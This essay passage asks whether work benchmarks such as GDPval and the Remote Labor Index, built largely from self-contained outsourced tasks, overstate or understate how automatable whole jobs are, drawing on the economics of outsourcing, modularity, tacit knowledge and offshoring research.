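# Do benchmarks built from outsourceable work misstate how automatable jobs are?

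## What is the worry about benchmarks built from outsourced work?

A work benchmark is a fixed set of job-like tasks that researchers use to score an AI system, usually by comparing its output with a professional's work on the same task. Two of the best known date from autumn 2025. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built the Remote Labor Index mostly from projects that freelancers had already done for paying clients. An earlier OpenAI benchmark, SWE-Lancer, used freelance software work in the same way.

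Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) observe in *Harder Than the Task* that readers often take benchmark results as evidence about entire jobs and as an early sign of job losses. Scale AI opened its announcement of the Remote Labor Index by asking whether AI can automate jobs.

A stranger could do the tasks in these benchmarks from a written brief. Firms often outsource work, meaning they pay someone outside the firm, at home or abroad, to do it. But they presumably choose what to outsource with some care. If the work they send out differs from the work they keep in ways that affect how well an AI can do it, a score on outsourceable tasks may be a poor guide to how automatable employees' jobs are.

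### A ring and a complaint

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut centre stone (a long oval with a point at each end) instead of its emerald-cut one (a rectangle with clipped corners). The client supplied a reference photo and a specification table, and the freelancer had to return an updated 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose gold and yellow gold.

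AI systems got the same brief. Scale AI describes an early attempt at what looks like this project, in which the agent ignored the client's picture and sent back two newly generated rings that did not match each other. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the index, the ring from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of earlier AI efforts but still unprofessional, because the model had put little effort into the prongs that hold the stone. Anyone with an eye for jewellery can check that verdict without knowing who the client is or how the design studio runs.

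O*NET OnLine, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists fifteen tasks for customer service representatives, including referring unresolved grievances to the right department for further investigation. Suppose an in-house representative at an appliance company has two unhappy customers and a manager with time for only one. The first customer is threatening to sue, as he has every year since he bought the machine. The second is polite, buys for a hotel chain, and mentioned that the replacement part had failed too. A good representative refers the polite customer's complaint to the manager. That choice takes some history with both customers rather than advanced skill, and it helps to have heard from a colleague that the part is failing elsewhere. None of this is on the complaint form, and nobody can grade the decision immediately, because it may not be clear for a month whether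 it was right.

Many firms outsource their call centres, with written rules about when to escalate. So the contrast is between duties rather than whole occupations, and a single occupation can include some duties that are easy to outsource and others that are not.

### The vocabulary

A *task* is a small unit of work that turns inputs into an output, such as redrawing the ring or deciding which complaint to send up. A *job* is the set of tasks that one person is responsible for. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes ordinary employment as a bundle that includes emails, meetings, subordinates and clients, and contrasts it with freelance platforms, which work as spot markets for short projects. Calling a job a bundle can also imply, more strongly, that the tasks stay together because one person does them better than several people would separately. For example, the representative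 who answers the phone notices that three callers this week had the same broken part, which helps with recommending product improvements, another of the fifteen tasks on the O*NET list.

The *pass rate* of a benchmark is the share of its tasks on which judges find the AI's output acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) calls its version the automation rate. For each of the index's 240 projects, three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, and the comparable figure is the share of comparisons in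 which the AI's version beat or tied the professional's. Both figures describe the tasks in the benchmark, so a pass rate of 15.8% does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of jobs or of anyone's working week.

*Modular work* is work that someone can do separately, because little passes between it and other work and the parties agree in advance on what does. The ring is modular because a photo and a table go in, and a model and some pictures come out. Barres and colleagues use an older term for something close to this, the organisation theorist James Thompson's "pooled interdependence", in which people work largely separately while contributing to a common result. At the far end of Thompson's scale, each person's output is the other's input, so both have to keep adjusting, as when a lawyer drafts a contract while negotiating its terms with the client and opposing counsel.

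A *specification* is a written statement of what the buyer wants and how they will judge it. For the ring, the specification is the brief and the table. Instructions between colleagues are usually much less detailed ("can you sort out the hotel people before Friday?"), but they work because both people already know who the hotel people are and what sorting them out would involve.

Much of what fills that gap is *tacit knowledge*, which is what people know but have not put into words, or cannot. If nobody has written down that a manager dislikes Friday escalations, a firm can tell an AI by adding a line to a file, but an experienced nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong may be impossible to put into words. Benchmarks rarely test either kind. Barres and colleagues used an AI model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks and found tacit knowledge in two of them.

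*Embedded work* relies on a particular organisation's people, history, systems and unwritten practice. Barres and colleagues give the example of a human resources employee who must settle the service dates (the dates from which the company counts years of employment) of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may conflict or be confidential, and the deadline may be close. The researchers use the case to distinguish technical difficulty, which remains when the worker already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which comes from having to find those things, reconcile them or get them from somebody else. Settling the service dates is technically easy but organisationally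 hard, whereas the ring is the reverse.

### Three meanings of "automatable"

When someone calls work automatable, they may mean that an AI can finish a task with no person involved. For example, a client sends an AI system a design brief for a ring, accepts the result, and never hires a designer. The Remote Labor Index measures automation in this strict sense. Scale AI says it tests whether the AI can be the freelancer, rather than a helpful assistant on parts of the project.

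Others mean that AI cuts the hours a person needs. This is assistance, since the designer gets a rough model from the AI, fixes the prongs and remains responsible for the result. Much of the best-known evidence on AI and work concerns assistance, even where the headlines suggest otherwise. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how widely one set of estimates from 2023 has spread. Those estimates put 80% of American workers in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are "exposed" to language models, and 19% in occupations where at least half are. A task counted as exposed if a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least 50% with no loss of quality, so a person might still be needed to do it. GDPval covers both automation and assistance, since Patwardhan and colleagues report a pass rate and also estimate the time an expert saves by trying the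 model first, checking its output, and doing the work personally if the output isn't satisfactory.

The remaining meaning is that the job disappears. Mazeika and colleagues note that "calculator" was once an occupation, which electronic calculators ended. However, a job may survive the automation of most of its tasks if the rest still need a person. Jobs can also disappear when no task is fully automated. If AI assistance halves the hours each design takes and orders stay the same, a studio with ten designers has work for five. If lower prices double the orders, it still needs all ten. Mazeika and colleagues think AI may differ from the calculator because it is general, so it could also do the new jobs that workers retrain for.

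A pass rate on a work benchmark is a measurement of automation, task by task. The quantity most people want is about whole jobs.

### The selection argument

The case for distrusting the step from tasks to jobs runs as follows.

1. Firms tend to outsource work that is easy to separate from the rest, easy to specify and easy to check.
2. People who build work benchmarks draw on that work, or on tasks with the same properties, because a benchmark too needs self-contained assignments and results that a judge can mark.
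3. AI systems do better on work with those properties than on work without them, since a clear brief helps a machine for much the same reasons that it helps a stranger.
4. The benchmark's pass rate is therefore higher than the rate AI would achieve on the work that stays inside, and anyone who reads it as an estimate for whole jobs will overestimate.

Statisticians call this kind of error selection bias, which occurs when the way a sample is chosen is related to what it is used to measure. The tasks in these benchmarks come from work that can be outsourced, so they are weaker evidence about how automatable the rest of a job is.

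The claim that firms sort their work this way can be tested against decades of outsourcing, and it could be wrong. Firms also outsource to get lower wages or a skill they need only twice a year, and neither motive has much to do with how neatly defined the work is.

Mazeika and colleagues report that they kept only projects whose brief and files were sufficient on their own, and that they avoided work that inherently needs a team or a conversation with the client. GDPval is a less clear example of a benchmark built from outsourced work. Its tasks come from the professional experience of people with an average of 14 years in their occupations, at employers such as Boeing and the US Department of Justice, so many of the tasks probably reflect work that employees did in-house. But the experts wrote up each task as a request with reference files, and once that request existed, somebody could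 have outsourced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues, who created GDPval, call its tasks "precisely-specified and one-shot".

The worry depends mostly on the claim that AI does better on outsourced work than on work embedded in an organisation. Neither benchmark can confirm this, because neither includes embedded work for comparison. Barres and colleagues checked both for six features of organisational life, including dependence on other people's work and divided authority, and found that neither benchmark is described as having any of them. AI's untested ability to do embedded work may turn out strong or weak. Barres and colleagues do not regard finding one's way around an organisation as a uniquely human capability. If AI systems do embedded work about as well as outsourced work, the sample is still unrepresentative but the score is not biased.

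OpenAI, which builds such benchmarks, shares part of the worry. Its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) concedes that most jobs are more than a list of written tasks, and gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right thing to produce. The news site Transformer, in *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, also pointed to what happens between tasks, such as meetings and the slow building of trust with clients. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues more generally that a score supports claims about the activity, setting and work product that the benchmark tested, and that broader conclusions need further tests.

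### The opposite possibility

The bias could also run the other way, with outsourced projects harder for AI than much of what employees do all day.

United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* took the familiar view of the index's first result. It called the 2.5% a score on "the easy stuff", saying the builders had left out customer service and project management because they were even harder. Mazeika and colleagues, who built the index, give different reasons for their exclusions. They wanted projects that one freelancer could finish alone and that judges could assess straight away. They also dropped content writing because AI could already do many of the projects in that category, and that choice lowers the score.

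Firms often outsource work they cannot do themselves, and the Remote Labor Index reflects this. It includes many projects in 3D modelling, animation, architecture and game design, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. By contrast, the customer service tasks on O*NET OnLine include keeping records of calls, preparing change-of-address records and telling customers the outcome of a claim. An AI could fail at the index's design work and still do these tasks well. A clear specification does not by itself make a task easy, either. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply everything in advance, but in the same month of 2025 the best system on each matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of GDPval deliverables and 2.5% of the index's projects.

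The test conditions may also be harsher than those in an office. The agents were told not to ask questions, and they had to return a finished package that a judge would accept or reject as a whole. An employee can show a colleague a half-finished draft or ask what the manager meant, and an AI inside a firm could do the same. If the firm allowed it, the AI could also read old tickets and emails and learn some of the history that no brief contains.

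On this view, the index understates how automatable whole jobs are. Both errors may occur within one occupation, with the score too low for the representative's forms and call records and too high for deciding which complaint to escalate.

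## Why does some work leave the firm while other work stays inside?

The selection argument begins with the claim that firms tend to outsource work that is easy to separate from the rest, specify and check. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked more generally why firms exist when people could buy each piece of work from one another. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier and settling the terms. When these make buying more expensive than having an employee do the work, the work stays inside the firm.

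That does not explain which work is expensive to buy. Much of the answer comes from people who were thinking about how to build complicated things and said little about contracts.

### Nearly separate parts

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, compared two imaginary watchmakers whose watches each had 1,000 parts. Tempus assembled each watch in one go, and it fell to pieces whenever he put it down to answer the phone. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten units into a larger one, and made the watch from ten of those, so an interruption undid only the unit he was working on. If each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts (0.99 to the power of 1,000), while Hora finishes about nine in ten of his units (0.99 to the power of 10). Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but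 he loses about five parts' worth of work per interruption, while Tempus loses about a hundred. From these figures, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch.

Few real systems separate into parts as cleanly as Hora's watch. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. His example was a building that loses no heat to the outside, with well-insulated walls between rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ, and the whole building reaches one temperature after a few days. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. Over the following days the other rooms affect it only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough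 to track the changes.

Simon thought boundaries between departments work much like the walls between rooms. People in the same department deal with each other more than with people outside it, partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time.

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the computer scientist David Parnas divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The first version had a module for each processing step, which was the usual practice. In the second, each module hid a design decision that was likely to change, such as how the program stores lines of text in memory. Changing the storage method meant altering every module in the first version but only one in the second. Other modules used that module through an interface, a fixed list of what they can request and what they get back. Programmers could therefore work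 on different modules without knowing much about each other's.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School applied the idea to a whole industry in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Before the 1960s, according to Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), engineers had to design each new computer system from scratch because its parts depended so heavily on each other. IBM's System/360 was the first modular family of computers. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, a paper drawn from the book, defines "design rules" as the visible decisions that every module's designers must follow, and hidden decisions as those that affect only their own module.

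IBM wanted its new architecture to simplify its product lines and make upgrades easier for customers. The architecture had about 25 modules, and other firms soon began selling IBM's customers disk drives that were better value than IBM's own, which surprised and annoyed IBM's managers (Baldwin 2007, *Where do transactions come from?*). Outsiders could make the drives because IBM's engineers had already decided what would pass between a disk drive and the rest of the machine.

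### Defining, counting and paying

Baldwin used this history to develop a theory of where contracts occur. She describes production as a network of tasks, with materials, energy and information passing between the people who do them. A *transaction* is a transfer that both sides have agreed on and one side pays for. To turn a transfer into a transaction, the parties have to define what is changing hands, count it (which includes checking its quality) and pay for it, which requires each to decide what it is worth. Baldwin calls the cost of this work "mundane transaction costs". The economist Oliver Williamson had concentrated on a different cost, the harm that parties to a deal can do by exploiting each other.

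Mundane costs are low where little passes between two groups, which Baldwin calls a "thin crossing point". Her example is a medieval smithy and a kitchen with five workers each. Within each, everyone hands things or information to everyone else, but only a finished pot hook passes between the two. The smith and the cook both know what a pot hook is, and the cook knows what it is worth to her. If the smith sold half-made hooks, they would have to talk for much longer. Baldwin argues that the finished hook would be the right place for the sale even if the cooks could forge and the smiths could cook, because each side would still have its own interests and would not know what was happening in the other's workshop that day.

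A laptop maker and the firm that designs its disk drives are in a harder position because each design depends on the other. If the contract covers only finished drives, the drive maker isn't paid for answering the laptop engineers' questions, so it will skimp on answers. The laptop maker can also push the price down once the drive maker has paid to develop a drive that suits this laptop. A contract that paid for every exchange of information would be impractically long and would give the engineers a reason to create unnecessary exchanges.

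Baldwin draws the trade-off as a graph, which can be written in symbols. Let *k* be the number of transfers the contract covers, *B* the benefit of using an outside specialist, *M(k)* the mundane costs and *O(k)* the cost of opportunism. *M* rises with *k*. *O* falls at first, as the contract closes loopholes, then rises as people learn to game it. The contract is worth having only if *B* is greater than *M(k)* + *O(k)* for some *k*. If there is no such *k*, the two firms would do better to merge. A long relationship lowers both costs, because the parties can leave small matters unpriced and settle up later. A large enough *B* can justify outsourcing even work that is hard to separate.

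Most transfers inside a company are not transactions. Baldwin describes a chief mould-maker who noticed, on a routine check, that friction was about to damage a mould. Another mould-maker helped with the precision grinding, and they saved it. Nobody knew before the check that help would be needed, so nobody could have priced it. Baldwin calls places where people help each other like this "transaction-free zones", and sees a corporation as one such zone with transactions around its edge. She adds that a group is a prime candidate for outsourcing if a few simple measures capture everything it contributes.

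### A logo and a discount

Suppose the appliance company from the earlier example wants a new logo and also wants to change the discount it gives large customers.

For the logo, the company sends a designer its name, its colours, a list of file formats and some logos the directors like, and the designer sends back files. The two sides can define the job (a mark that is legible on a phone and works in one colour), set the quantity (three concepts and two rounds of revisions) and agree a fee, since designers sell enough logos for there to be a going rate. The designer can do the work without knowing how the company handles warranty claims, and the company doesn't need to know why the designer chose a particular curve.

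The directors also want the logo to look trustworthy, which they will struggle to define. Baldwin reports a similar difficulty in a 1994 deal. A car manufacturer that wanted a new plastic for its interiors specified eight requirements, with a test for each, but it also wanted a "rich, lustrous appearance", which its designers could neither define nor measure. The manufacturer and its supplier sent samples back and forth until they had solved the problem, and they neither counted nor charged for this work. A client and a logo designer do much the same in their rounds of revisions. So even work well suited to outsourcing may be only mostly modular.

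Before the company can change the discount, even if it is only lowering the qualifying order from 50 machines to 30, somebody has to ask the sales team which customers would order differently, the finance team how much margin the company can lose, and customer service whether the hotel chain is about to leave over a faulty part. Each answer changes what to ask next. Once the policy is in force, salespeople will promise exceptions, and somebody will have to decide which to honour.

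An outside consultant could do all this, but the contract would be hard to write because it would need a way to measure whether a discount policy is better. If the consultant's fee depends on sales, the discounts will be too large, and if it depends on margin, they will be too small. Next year's profit is closer to what the company wants, but it also depends on what competitors do.

The company could outsource part of the problem by giving the consultant three years of orders and asking how much more each type of customer would buy at each discount. This part is modular because the company has settled what goes out and what should come back. Firms sometimes rearrange work to make it modular. Baldwin describes a software company that had a supplier's licensed code spread throughout its product. The company feared that the supplier would raise the price, so its engineers moved all of that code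 into a separate module. Whether work can leave a firm therefore depends partly on how the firm has organised it. In the discount case, though, somebody inside the company still has to decide what to do with the consultant's estimate.

### Contracts with gaps, and effort that nobody can measure

Contract economists have reached similar conclusions. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis consider a buyer, such as someone commissioning a building, who must choose how much to spend on the specification before work begins. Fully specifying a complicated project is very expensive, so a sensible buyer leaves gaps, which lead to changes once building starts. A fixed price encourages the builder to keep costs down, but the two sides must negotiate every change. Reimbursing the builder's costs makes changes easy but gives the builder little reason to economise.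 Simple projects therefore suit detailed designs and fixed prices, while complicated ones suit looser designs and reimbursement.

In *Complexity, Flexibility, and the Make-or-Buy Decision* (2002), Tadelis extended the argument to the choice between making something and buying it. Employment resembles reimbursement because a manager can change instructions without renegotiating a contract. On this account, firms should keep work in-house if they expect it to change partway through, like the discount policy.

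Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom focused more on measurement. In their 1991 and 1994 papers, a worker has several duties, some easier to measure than others. If pay depends on what the firm can measure, the worker neglects the rest. A call centre paid per call, for instance, has a reason to hurry callers off the phone. When the neglected duties matter enough, the firm may do better to pay a salary and limit what else the worker may do, which is roughly what a job is. In 1984, the marketing scholars Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein similarly found that electronic component makers were more likely to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents when individual salespeople were harder to evaluate.

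Some work leaves the firm even though it is hard to check. A firm that needs a contract translated into Korean may have nobody who can judge the translation, but it will probably still hire an agency because it can rely on the agency's reputation.

Another theory is the "property rights" approach, which Bostanci and Kambhampati (2022) summarise in *A Theory of Firm Boundaries with Long-Run Incentives and At-Will Employment*. In this approach, whoever owns an asset controls its use in situations the contract does not cover. The firm should hire when its own investments in the relationship matter more, and outsource when the other party's do. They note that such theories suit physical inputs better than services. It is hard to name an asset whose ownership would settle whether to hire a management consultant or contract with one.

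### Knowledge that is hard to move

Specifications and checks both require moving information between people, and some information is expensive to move. In a 1994 paper, *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel called such information "sticky". Its stickiness is the cost of getting it to the person who needs it, in a form that person can use. He argued that problem-solving tends to happen where the sticky information is. If both sides have some, the work moves back and forth between them, or they split the problem so that each part needs only one side's information. The designer has the sticky information about what makes a logo good, so the work goes to the designer. For the discount, the sales team has most of the sticky information.

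Information can be sticky because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or because the people who have it cannot put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made this last kind famous in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick a friend's face out of a crowd but cannot explain how. Police can help a witness describe a face by offering pictures of noses and mouths to choose from, but the witness still cannot explain how they matched the pictures to the face they remember.

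Polanyi argues that people rely on some things while attending to others. Someone hammering a nail feels the handle against the palm but attends to the nail. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers is likely to stumble. The tacit part of a skill is whatever the person relies on in this way, and it is hard to describe because attending to it disrupts the performance.

A correct description is not always useful either. Polanyi worked out that cyclists stay upright by steering into a curve whose sharpness, for a given angle of imbalance, is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the formula does not teach anyone to ride. Polanyi concluded that the written rules of a craft help only people who already have some grasp of it. Written knowledge also depends on tacit knowledge. To use a map, for example, someone has to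 know how to read it and match it to the hills in front of them.

No specification is therefore complete, and outsourced work can involve a great deal of tacit knowledge. A logo brief works because the designer has years of practice that nobody wrote into it, just as a jeweller knows how the prongs on a ring should look. People learn this kind of knowledge in a trade, so a firm can buy it along with the worker's time. Other tacit knowledge is specific to one organisation, such as which director has to be happy with a decision for it to last, and a supplier can usually acquire it only by spending time there. The theories explain why firms would keep work that needs this second kind of knowledge, but they don't imply that outsourced work is unskilled.

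Some unwritten knowledge would be easy to write down, such as a manager's dislike of Friday escalations. Polanyi was not much interested in this kind, but it matters for outsourcing because writing it down adds to the cost of specifying the work.

### Do firms actually divide work this way?

In an early test, *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry* (1982), Kirk Monteverde and David Teece studied 133 components used by Ford and General Motors. They found that the companies were more likely to make a component in-house if it was rated as needing more engineering effort to develop. They reasoned that whoever develops a component gains know-how, which would make an outside supplier expensive to replace. The result also fits Baldwin's theory, since a part that takes a lot of engineering probably also takes a lot of conversation. But the study does not show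 whether the companies were avoiding conversation with outsiders or dependence on them.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, reviewed 142 studies of a broader idea, that organisations divide along the same lines as the things they make. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each do one task in a project, and the only dependency is that Bob's task relies on Alice's. If the hypothesis is right, Alice and Bob will talk regularly, sit near each other or work for the same employer, while Carol could work elsewhere, for a different employer. The organisation can also shape the product. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that people who design systems end up copying their organisation's communication structure.

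Of the 142 studies, 68 looked at whether the two patterns matched:

| What the studies looked at | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within firms | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| How firms manage knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All studies of firms | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
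| Open collaborative projects, mostly software | 5 | 3 | 10 |

The row on buyers and suppliers is the most relevant to outsourcing. In 13 of its 17 studies, firms were more likely to outsource a component if it was modular. However, as Baldwin notes, a 2006 study of notebook computers by Glenn Hoetker found that firms changed suppliers more often for modular parts but were no more likely to outsource them.

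Open collaborative projects are the largest exception to the tendency to keep interdependent work inside one firm. Volunteers who have never met often write software whose parts depend heavily on each other, which Colfer and Baldwin attribute to digital tools that let people coordinate in new ways. Firms can also manage close dependence on a supplier by building a lasting relationship, as Baldwin's trade-off allows.

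The remaining studies were about whether mirroring improves performance. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 cases and badly in six, mostly because those six failed to respond to an innovation that cut across their internal divisions. Unmirrored organisations did well in 13 cases and badly in ten. Researchers tend to study successful companies, so these counts probably make such companies' practices look more effective than they are.

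Firms also misjudge which work they can separate. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford and other carmakers tried to hand the design and testing of whole modules to suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, because the parts of a car affected each other in ways its engineers had not yet worked out. Hyundai went more slowly and appeared to be succeeding.

All this is reasonably good evidence that separability affects what firms outsource, at least for manufactured products and software, but the evidence for office work is much weaker. Colfer and Baldwin's sample includes 39 studies of software and 19 of cars, but only two of banking and one of professional services.

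### Firms know more than they make

A firm that outsources a task may still know how to do it. In a 2001 paper, Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt reported that aircraft engine makers bought components from suppliers, including parts of the engine's control system, but kept their own engineers and research in the same fields. The technologies in an engine improve at different rates, and a change in one can have unexpected effects on another, so somebody has to understand enough of all of them to fit the pieces together. They wrote that firms "know more than they make". Colfer and Baldwin's review included 20 studies of organisations that were only partly mirrored, many of them because they kept knowledge well beyond their own tasks, and all 20 organisations performed well.

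This is a problem for the simplest version of the modular theory, in which a buyer needs to know only what comes through the interface. The same happens on a smaller scale with the logo. Someone at the appliance company has to write the brief, choose among the three concepts, notice that one looks like a competitor's mark, and get the vans repainted. The designer's contract doesn't include that work, but the designer's work would be useless without it.

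Besides lower wages and rarely needed skills, firms may outsource because they want someone independent, a motive that Bostanci and Kambhampati model. An internal auditor who does the job well may implicate colleagues or bosses, which makes staying at the firm harder, and an auditor who expects this has a reason not to look too closely. An outside auditor who will leave anyway doesn't have that reason. In the model, outsourcing is best when doing the job well makes the same person's later work much harder and a replacement is cheap to find. Auditing needs deep access to a firm's records and people, so firms that outsource it are sending out work that is far from self-contained.

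### What outsourced work should look like

If these theories are broadly right, outsourced work should have the following properties more often than work that stays inside the firm. None is strictly required, since a large enough saving or a trusted supplier can make up for a missing one.

- Little passes between the worker and the rest of the firm while the work is under way.
- The buyer can write an adequate specification in advance, and does not expect to change it much.
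- The buyer can judge the result soon after delivery, or can rely on the supplier's reputation.
- The result covers most of what the buyer cares about, so paying for it does not lead the supplier to neglect something important.
- The buyer's own information is cheap to hand over, and any tacit knowledge the work needs belongs to the trade.
- The supplier does not have to build up much know-how that is useful to only one buyer.
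- The work often calls for a specialist whom the buyer does not employ, so it can be difficult even when the brief is clear.

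## What has been outsourced in practice, and did forecasts of it hold?

Most of the evidence that firms outsource separable work comes from cars, computers and software. For services, the best evidence comes from research on offshoring, which means moving work to another country. Outsourcing means hiring another firm to do the work, which may be in the same country. The two overlap, but a bank that opens its own software office in Bangalore has offshored the work without outsourcing it.

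### Which work multinationals keep close

In a 2011 paper, *Adaptation and the Boundary of Multinational Firms*, the economists Arnaud Costinot, Lindsay Oldenski and James Rauch compared American imports from related companies with those from independent suppliers. They used O*NET to rate how much the work in each industry involves making decisions and solving problems. The less routine an industry's work, the larger the share of its imports that came from related companies. They reasoned that non-routine work creates problems that a contract can't cover in advance, and that people inside one firm adapt to these more easily. Tadelis's argument about changing instructions partway through predicts the same pattern.

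Oldenski (2011), in *Export Versus FDI and the Communication of Complex Information*, instead studied whether American multinationals do the work they sell to foreign customers at home and export the result, or do it through an affiliate in the customer's country. Oldenski compared exports with affiliates' sales in 54 manufacturing and 32 service industries, across 88 countries, in 1994, 1999 and 2004, using an industry's need for creative thinking as a proxy for how hard its work is to specify.

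The ratio of exports to affiliate sales averaged about 1.5. It was about 0.22 higher in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on creative thinking, so firms tended to do complex work at home. It was about 0.3 lower in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on working with the public, because that work tends to move to where the customers are. Both effects were modest, but larger than those of distance, wages or tax rates.

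Oldenski's explanation is that a head office can set clear standards in advance for data entry or plain T-shirts but struggles to do so for more abstract work. Because the affiliates belong to the same company, the result is better evidence about the cost of moving knowledge than about the cost of contracts, and it fits von Hippel's idea of sticky information better than Coase's theory. It also covers whole industries, so it cannot show which tasks within an industry moved.

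### What it costs to hand work over

Firms outsource complex work, but doing so can bring costs beyond the supplier's fee. In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) studied six software projects that a large German financial company had outsourced to Indian suppliers. From 27 interviews, they identified four kinds of extra cost: specifying and designing the software, transferring knowledge, checking the supplier's work, and coordinating the two teams.

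These costs were generally higher when the work needed more knowledge of the company. One of the most expensive projects was meant to replace two current-account systems that the company had built up over almost 30 years, with business rules that even the department using the systems no longer knew about. The company had expected the supplier to do 60% of the work, but one manager said it did 30% and the company's own staff did the rest. A web portal for corporate customers needed much less knowledge of the company, and its extra costs were fairly low. The manager of a payments system estimated that 60% of the knowledge the supplier needed was on paper and the rest was "in the people's heads".

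Dibbern and colleagues found little sign that the suppliers were exploiting the client. The suppliers' staff were motivated but did not understand the client's business, so the client spent more time explaining and checking. This extra work is closer to Baldwin's mundane transaction costs than to the opportunism that worried Williamson. The nearest thing to opportunism was the staffing, since many of the suppliers' people came straight from university and often left. Suppliers that had worked on related projects for the client caused fewer extra costs, but still some.

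The study covers only one company, and nobody there had recorded the hours staff spent helping the suppliers, so the researchers had to estimate the extra costs from interviews. A larger survey found a similar pattern. In *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring*, Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013) analysed 531 cases in which 183 American and European firms had moved services abroad, about half of them to outside suppliers. They found that the firm saved less than it had expected in 48% of cases. They had excluded the few cases that saved more than expected, so the share across all cases is probably slightly lower.

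When firms used outside suppliers, they overestimated their savings by more on types of work that suppliers rated as complex or as closely tied to the client's own processes. Neither rating made a measurable difference when firms used their own staff abroad. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but the survey measured the gap between expected and actual savings rather than cost. Outsourcing and in-house offshoring saved about the same amount on average, and outsourcing fell further short of expectations because firms had expected more from it.

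So some of the work outside firms at any given time is there because somebody underestimated how hard it would be to hand over.

### Outsourced work is often not modular

According to the theory, firms are more likely to outsource modular work. They can still outsource work that isn't modular, and they outsource a lot of it.

In the survey that Larsen and colleagues used, suppliers rated each type of service from 1 to 5 on how often they interacted with the client and how far their work depended on the client's processes. The averages were 3.9 and 3.6, and the lowest scores for any type of service were 3.6 and 3.4. Suppliers may overstate how closely they work with clients, but these scores suggest that they did more than receive a brief and send back a file.

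In four of the six German projects, the suppliers kept some staff at the client's offices during the main phase of the work. The supplier for the payments system had three people on site and twelve in India, working with seven of the company's employees and two outside consultants. Rai and colleagues (2009) note that firms offshore complex, customised strategic systems as well as routine ones.

Complexity can even lead a firm to outsource work. According to *Managing Export Complexity* (2022), exporters buy more professional and business services as their operations become harder to coordinate. One possible reason is that managers have limited attention and would rather spend it on what the firm does best. This finding is consistent with Baldwin's trade-off.

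The appliance company from the earlier examples might use several kinds of outsourcing at once. A freelancer designs its logo and never speaks to anyone there again. A call centre supplier has answered its phones for six years, and one of the supplier's agents knows the hotel chain's history better than a new employee does. A contractor sits with the finance team, goes to its meetings and knows which director has to approve a discount. A consultant spends three months interviewing everyone about why the sales and finance teams disagree. None of these people are employees of the company, but only the logo designer does work that a stranger could do from a written brief.

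Most work on freelance platforms is at the logo designer's end of this range. The platforms make it easier for strangers to deal with each other. Upwork, the largest, shows clients a freelancer's record of satisfied customers and holds payments in escrow. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of freelance projects, which its builders filtered further, so it is a sample of the most separable outsourced work. It would be a poor guide even to the work of the call centre agent and the contractor.

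Benchmark builders filter out more tasks than firms do when choosing what to outsource, so the selection argument does not need a sharp line between outsourced and in-house work.

### Forecasts from the features of jobs

People have tried before to predict what will happen to jobs from the features of the work. In the 2000s, many American economists worried that the internet would let firms offshore office work as they had offshored manufacturing. Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could move the work abroad. He estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs were or would become potentially offshorable "within a decade or two".

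The index ran from 0 to 100 and was based on whether someone has to do the work in a particular place and whether its quality suffers when they deliver it remotely. A janitor has to be in the building, but a data entry clerk does not. The index did not account for how hard the work is to specify or how much it depends on colleagues.

Blinder did not estimate how many jobs would actually be offshored, but he expected the number to be large. In slides for a November 2007 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, he wrote that the offshoring of service jobs might be the most important issue in political economy for the next generation.

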